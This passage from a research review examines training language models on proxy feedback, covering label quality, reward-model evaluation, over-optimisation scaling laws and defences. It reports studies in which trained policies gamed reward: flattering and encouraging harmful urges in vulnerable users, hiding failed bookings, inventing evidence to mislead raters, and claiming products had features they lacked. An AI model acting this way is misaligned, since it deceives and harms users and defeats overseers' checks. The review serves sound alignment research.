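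The errors did make the simulation more realistic in one respect. When the researchers trained on human feedback and kept pushing the reward higher, the win rate rose and then fell. The next section explains this over-optimisation. The 13 simulated annotators with added errors reproduced the decline, while the single GPT-4 prompt did not. With GPT-4's labels, picking the best of 1,024 answers appeared much better than PPO, but with human feedback PPO had the higher win rate, 55 per cent to 51.

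Most of the decline came from randomly reversing labels. Without the reversals, even the varied pool of 13 annotators showed no decline. Dubois and colleagues tested error rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent and chose 25 because it was the lowest rate that produced a decline. The simulator therefore matches the human pattern partly because they tuned it to do so. In the GPT-4 experiment, GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so people might have noticed a decline that GPT-4 missed.

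### People against a perfect scorer

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) separates agreement on labels from the quality of the resulting policy. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of short videos, and the majority choice became the label. The synthetic labels came from the task's hand-written scoring formula, not a language model.

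In the table, a score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the formula. The early scores come from a test after the first round of labels, and the late scores come from training after the last round.

| Task | Labels that matched, first round | Early: human / synthetic | Late: human / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
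| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Human and synthetic labels agreed least often on the running task, yet the early policies differed least there. Policies trained on human labels did better early in training on all three tasks, and those trained on synthetic labels did better late. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that human labels helped early because people could call a tie when both movements were hopeless, whereas the synthetic labels always marked one movement as better.

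High agreement among people didn't guarantee good training either. Their agreement (kappa) rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just when the policies trained on their labels began to fall behind. Policies trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement did better than those trained on the 100 with the least. But they did worse than policies trained on 100 random pairs at standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87).

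We can learn little about model judges from the late advantage of synthetic labels. The formula that produced those labels also measured the policies' success, so they were correct by definition. No such formula exists for how helpful an answer is. Some of the human "errors" may also have come from a different idea of the task, since the figure that people trained to walk had learned to run.

Two lessons do carry over to language models. A developer can't tell how good a trained policy is from how well two sets of labels agree, and discarding every contested pair can remove useful information, although Gao and colleagues found that dropping low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of error. People may also find answers harder to compare as a chatbot improves, as they seemed to with the walkers, but this experiment can't establish that.

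### AI labels against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, is the best-known direct comparison of human and AI labels for training language models. The researchers trained small PaLM 2 models on three tasks, using either human labels or labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. The results below show how often people preferred the trained model to the model it started from for summaries and helpful dialogue, and the share of answers that people judged harmless for harmless dialogue. Reward-model accuracy is the share of new human choices that the reward model predicted correctly.

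| Task | Reward-model accuracy: human / AI labels | Result: human / AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% / 74.2% | 73% / 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% / 67.8% | 64% / 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% / 69.7% | 76% / 88% |

AI labels produced less accurate reward models than human labels did on every task, but the models trained against those reward models were about as good on two tasks and better on the third. The accuracy test somewhat favours human labels, because its correct answers came from the same source as those labels. When people compared the summariser trained with AI labels to the one trained with human labels, they chose each half the time.

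Lee and colleagues also varied the quality of the AI labels, and training appeared to tolerate considerable error. A labeller the same size as the model in training agreed with people on 62.7 per cent of summary pairs, compared with 78.0 per cent for the largest labeller. People preferred the trained model to its starting point 68 per cent of the time with the smaller labeller and 71 per cent with the larger one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

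By contrast, in a comparison of two prompts for the same large labeller, the labels matched people's on 76.1 and 78.0 per cent of pairs. People preferred the summaries from the model trained on the second prompt's labels by 59 per cent to 41, or 55 to 45 after adjusting for length. Oddly, those labels produced the less accurate reward model (74.2 per cent against 77.9). Neither label agreement nor reward-model accuracy reliably predicted which summaries people would prefer.

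Results also depend on how training uses the labeller's judgements. When the small labeller scored summaries directly during training, people preferred the resulting model's summaries 60 per cent of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model built from the same labeller's judgements. The researchers suspect that the reward model lost some of the information in those judgements and went out of date as the policy changed.

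All these results come from policies saved at a favorable point in training. For each policy, Lee and colleagues shortlisted four saved versions with high rewards, then chose one by using a model judge and reading about a dozen answers. They didn't show what would have happened if training had continued.

More recent studies support the use of automated labels but rarely make such a direct comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still cites Lee and colleagues as its evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) comes closer, comparing 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dialogue data with labels from a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. In a small human evaluation, training on the classifier's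 labels gave better results than training on the original ones with IPO but worse results with DPO, so whether labels are good enough can depend on the training method.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained a model entirely on automated rewards. People preferred the trained model to its starting point in 50.7 per cent of comparisons and preferred the starting point in 8.7 per cent, with the rest tied. Model judges called fewer ties, preferring the trained model in 63.3 per cent and the starting point in 13.3 per cent. Excluding ties, the trained model won about 85 per cent of comparisons judged by people and 83 per cent of those judged by models. The human raters were few and not experts. The study did not include a model trained on human labels, so it shows an improvement over the starting point but not whether automated rewards work as well as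 human feedback.

Developers can also combine human and AI judgements, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did to select its preference data. Its reward models matched new human judgements 71.0 to 81.2 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Policies trained with them did better on automatic benchmarks than those trained with earlier reward models of similar size.

### Why accuracy on pairs is only a partial guide

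Researchers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the better answer a higher score. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy predicts the quality of the language model trained with the reward model, using a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one in a training pair, and an answer drawn from its ranking became the rejected one. Training on these pairs with DPO produced nine versions of Llama, one for each reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these versions with each other and with three unmodified models, casting 12,190 votes.

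The original model had an Arena score of 1178, and the trained versions ranged from 1172 to 1216. The best would beat the worst about 56 per cent of the time. Five versions scored higher than the original, and the other four scored slightly lower, within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not reliably produce higher scores. A 7-billion-parameter reward model led to a score of 1204, a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family led to 1173, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, led to the lowest score, 1172.

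Accuracy on pairs that real users had judged predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest kinds of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. Accuracy on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with these scores.

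Frick and colleagues also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 existing chatbots matched users' votes. This had almost no correlation with how good a model it trained, which is the most damaging result for premise 6. One likely reason, given under premise 3, is that both answers in a training pair came from the same model, so recognizing broad differences between systems didn't help. How well a proxy ranks finished systems, as in evaluation, is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be for training.

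The experiment covered only nine reward models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. All nine already scored well on RewardBench, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The experiment also used only one starting model and one round of DPO.

#### A worked example with two reward models

Accuracy measures how many pairs a reward model orders correctly, not how far apart it scores them. Suppose a policy gives one of four answers to a prompt, each 25 per cent of the time. Reward model X orders all four correctly but gives them nearly the same score. Reward model Y scores them far apart but swaps the middle two, so it gets five of the six pairs right.

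Suppose also that a training step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward − average reward), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100 per cent.

| Answer | True quality | Reward from X | Reward from Y | Probability after X | Probability after Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 25.8% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 25.2% | 20.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 24.7% | 25.1% |
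| 4 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 24.3% | 16.8% |

The policy's average quality starts at 5. One step with X raises it to 5.05, and one step with Y raises it to 5.57. Y improves the policy about 11 times as much as X does, even though Y makes a mistake.

Multiplying X's rewards by a large number would fix the problem in this example, so a fair comparison needs both models on the same scale. Even then, training with X can still be slow if most of its reward range separates competent answers from gibberish, which this policy hardly ever writes.

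Y's advantage also depends on where it makes its mistake. If it gave the highest reward to answer 4, the policy would quickly get worse. If the developer skipped training and picked the highest-scoring answer from several samples, X would always choose correctly, while Y would sometimes pick answer 3 over answer 2.

#### Evidence from trained models

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that, in general, a policy improves slowly when the reward model barely separates its answers. They measure separation by reward variance, which is how widely the rewards spread over the answers the policy is likely to write. The minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum, however accurate the reward model is.

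They then tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a separate, high-quality reward model in place of human preferences, which let them build a perfectly accurate reward model and compress its scores. The table compares that model with two of the reward models they trained, one on the policy's own answers and the other on answers in an existing dataset.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
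|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with perfect accuracy but compressed scores improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the reward models tested, the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment deliberately included the perfectly accurate model. A measure that combined variance with accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

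Early in training, an imperfect reward model could produce better policies than the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, however, the true quality of policies trained on imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore matters more as training continues, and a short trial can favour a reward model that would do worse in a long one.

High accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor guide to accuracy in training. The reward model in the table's second row was the most accurate of the five the researchers trained when they tested it on the dataset's answers, but the least accurate on the answers it would have to score during training. Developers can check the variance without human labels by sampling several answers to each prompt and seeing how widely the rewards differ. Checking accuracy on those answers still requires people or another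 trusted standard.

Both checks depend on the policy, so their results may not hold when the policy changes. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model.

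## What happens when a system is trained hard against the proxy

Training makes the policy write more of whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge scores too highly. The policy soon stops writing the mix of answers on which the judge's agreement with people was measured before training. This casts doubt on premise 7, which is that the agreement will hold for the answers that training produces.

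Suppose 2 per cent of a policy's answers cite a study that doesn't exist. People reject these answers and the proxy gives them its highest scores, but the two agree about everything else, so their agreement rate is 98 per cent. A developer has the policy write n answers to each prompt and returns the one the proxy scores highest. The returned answer will cite an invented study if any of the n answers does, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

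| Answers sampled per prompt | Chance of at least one invented study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 256 | 99% |

If the proxy picked the top-rated answer from 64 samples and ranked every answer with an invented study above every sound one, users would get an invented study in 73 per cent of answers. If it overrates the flawed answers only slightly, a flawed answer will often lose, because it has to beat the best of about 60 sound ones.

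Reinforcement learning can do the same damage gradually. In the previous section's worked example, each training step multiplied an answer's probability by exp(reward − average reward). If flawed answers earn one point more than sound ones, their share grows from 2 per cent to 53 per cent after four steps and 98 per cent after eight. The proxy has not changed, but its agreement with people on the policy's current answers has dropped from 98 per cent to 47 per cent after four steps and 2 per cent after eight.

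### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

To find the point where more training starts to hurt, researchers need the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

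They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new policy writes. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and 0.69 if every answer the policy now writes is twice as likely as before. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for 4 samples and 3.2 for 64. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

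best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how quickly the true score improves, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or about 150 samples. The small model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the true score fall.

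Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels improved gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 labels no reward model did much better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors can't easily explain the decline. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with equal spread, half of any gain in the score is real, so more training still improves quality, though by less than the score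 suggests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats a model judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias during training.

A gold reward model substitutes for people, but it doesn't get tired, and a persuasive answer can't sway it the way it can sway a person. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. They also warn that the formulas may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

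*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the scaling-law formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's verdicts are used to measure quality. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid overoptimization.

The other extension concerns the number of labels, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain can be no more than

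σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best true gain closely followed √log M (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted almost as well (0.990). A straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). If p is ignored, going from 1,000 to 1 million comparisons raises the limit by only about 40 per cent, which suggests that buying more cheap labels from a weak proxy does little to make up for its weakness. The researchers selected and reweighted answers that a fixed model had already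 written, and have not tested the law with human labels or by training a policy.

### Training against rubrics

A rubric looks harder to exploit than a single score because the judge has to check each criterion separately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The reward came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took no part in training and served as the standard.

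The first two rows of the table show how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority before training. The other two show how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the judge had just begun to credit during training.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
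| New credits rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3 per cent of all medical criteria. But by the end of training, about two thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong. The new credits matter here because the policy is learning to earn them.

Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, confirmed that the loss was real. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end.

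The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. The most common was marking a two-part criterion as met when the answer contained only one part. A stronger judge therefore helps a great deal, but its remaining errors are still biased in a way that a policy can learn.

A better judge also can't fix what the rubric leaves out. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, strong models that used the rubric preferred it to the untrained policy, while strong models that judged the answers as a whole preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for mentioning things, which encouraged longer answers with more claims. No people compared the two policies, so the preference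 for the untrained policy could partly reflect the judges' biases.

### Learning which users to exploit

In those experiments, the policy took advantage of a judge's mistakes. A policy can also take advantage of people who reward answers that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this feedback gaming and studies it in four settings, with language models playing all the users.

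| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes an urge to drink, gamble, steal or the like | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see that | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about trying something risky | To leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards it |
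| Political questions | The user's question gives away an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Each round went as follows.

1. The policy talked with simulated users for one or two turns, starting from situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. A model playing the user rated the policy's replies from 1 to 10. This was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini taking over for action advice.
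3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs up, and the sixteenth with the lowest as thumbs down.
4. A method called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, updated the policy.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medicine from work to sell. The trained policy called the plan clever and gave advice on not getting caught. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

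#### Two users in a hundred

Real people asking for help with an addiction don't all want encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users. As few as 2 per cent of them rewarded harmful replies. The policy learned to give harmful replies to those users and behave properly with the rest. It could identify those users because their background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

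The selection step may help explain how so few users had such an effect. The positive examples are the top 6.25 per cent of conversations. Once the policy has found replies that the vulnerable users rate very highly, their 2 per cent of conversations could supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

The policy could also learn to target vulnerable users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the researchers changed the notes so that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than before. When the opening messages gave no clue, it had to rely on how the conversation went, and it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

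Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and one of toxic language. Even policies trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. This is to be expected because a general test rarely contains the clue that sets off the behaviour.

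#### What the safeguards did

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce the harm. But they improved the policy's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

As a second safeguard, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead. This happened even though the researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the obvious cases, but the policy still learned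 harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. A current model would probably make a better filter than GPT-4o-mini, though it would have to recognise the subtler tactics as well as the lies.

#### How realistic the simulation is

Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the action-advice setting, users who take the harmful action have a good experience and give better ratings afterwards. They argue that the result requires only a small minority of users who reward bad behaviour. They expect such a minority because people like having their views confirmed, rate an answer before its effects are known, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Some may also reward harmful answers on purpose.

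The study is good evidence that feedback gaming can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would, because nobody compared the simulated ratings with real ones. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so they assumed that such users exist. Real thumbs-up data is also much sparser and noisier than a rating for every reply, which might slow or prevent the learning.

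### People can be misled too

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that replacing simulated users with real people may not solve the problem. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

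Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so as a proxy for human raters, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The proxy's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people. By the standard of premise 1, the proxy was almost as good as another rater.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgements of this task. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed after training with each reward.

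| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. On the reading questions, they got better at defending wrong answers by inventing evidence, quoting selectively, and arguing more consistently. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test that raters wrote, though the models had never seen those tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy rose and raters were misled far less often, so the flawed reward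 caused the problem.

This is a more serious problem for replacing users with simulated feedback than a proxy that drifts away from people's judgments. The policy learned to satisfy the proxy in ways that also won people's approval. The proxy and people could therefore still agree after training, but their agreement would not be evidence of quality because both approve the same wrong answers. The models were small and dated from 2023, and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures won't carry over to current systems. But raters often work quickly, and better models also produce errors that are harder to spot.

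#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

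| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations before release | Generally good results |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some felt its behaviour was "slightly" off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | The release process had none |
| Monitoring after release | A clear problem within two days |

OpenAI released the model because users in its A/B tests liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The tests measured thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. They were a poor check on the training because they relied partly on a signal OpenAI had just added to it. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

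OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also described its explanation as an early assessment. The episode still shows that real users can favour a model that serves them badly. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

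Feedback from real users is therefore a gold standard only for some questions. A thumbs up is good evidence that someone liked an answer, and under premise 5 users have knowledge that no rater has. But people usually click before they know whether the advice worked. To find out whether it did, a developer needs evidence that the policy's wording can't easily influence, such as hidden tests for a program or a check on what happened later. Any evidence the developer trains on stops being an independent check.

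### Defences during training

#### Staying close to the starting model

The usual defence is to penalise KL divergence from the starting model, so that agreement measured on that model's answers remains relevant. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

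KL divergence is also an average, so it can stay small even when a policy changes a lot for a few users. Suppose a policy behaves exactly as before with 98 per cent of users, but gives the other 2 per cent answers it was once about 485 million times less likely to give. The divergence is log(485 million), or about 20, for those users and 0 for everyone else, so the average is 0.4. Choosing the best of four answers produces a larger divergence than that. A limit on average divergence would therefore be unlikely to stop the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

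#### Fresh labels

Developers can also collect new human labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. This deals with premise 7 most directly, because it keeps measuring agreement on the right sample. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law would predict if a developer covered the same total distance in k rounds, with new labels each time:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

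Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd to the true score, and so does going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where retraining on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation but helped less with each round.

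New labels can't help when the feedback itself is at fault. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings on the current policy in every round, and the policy's behaviour kept getting worse. If the raters in Wen and colleagues' study had supplied new labels, they would have approved more wrong answers than before.

#### Several reward models

Another option is to train several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. Suppose three of them give a sound answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and a flawed answer 5, 1 and 1. The flawed answer has the higher average, but the sound one wins if the developer ranks answers by their lowest score. If all three models overrate the flawed answer and give it a 3, it wins on both the average and the lowest score.

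*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles using a gold reward model. With best-of-n sampling, the researchers saw no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Averaging the scores led to over-optimisation when 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. As with the panels of judges under premise 4, the benefit depends on the models making different mistakes.

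#### Watching a judge that takes no part in training

To catch the problem early, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to grade the policy every 20 steps, alongside the training judge. A steady gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to score well with the training judge specifically. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* also leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins.

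Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. It tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's reward peaked at or just before the last checkpoint in every run, so monitoring it would not have shown when to stop training.

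Developers can also change the reward during training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one system that adds criteria to counter each exploit it detects, and another that combines the rubric with a test of whether the code runs. The second approach is attractive for code because an answer that only looks right gets no reward, but advice and essays have no such test.

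#### Feedback after the consequences

The remaining defence is to change when people or models give their feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise customers on what to buy. The chatbot could see the features of three products. The customer could not see them and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

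Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and chose between two shops' chatbots. To check its choices, the researchers had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios. The model matched the majority in all 10, though that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74 per cent. When the researchers trained a chatbot on the simulated customer's immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but the true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

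Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customer find out whether the product met the requirement before giving feedback. The outcome depended only on the product's real features, so the chatbot was no longer rewarded for false claims. They compared the two kinds of training in a study of 200 real participants, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
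|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have seen nothing wrong. But participants who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

The method works well here partly because the consequences are simple. A table of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution, but no such table exists for career advice or a conversation about drinking. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when they are somewhat inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's words can't influence them. The outcomes also have to include whatever the chatbot might hide. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot recommended one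 for $950 as the only suitable model. A suitable one was available for $770, but customers learned only about the product they had bought, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for hiding the cheaper one.
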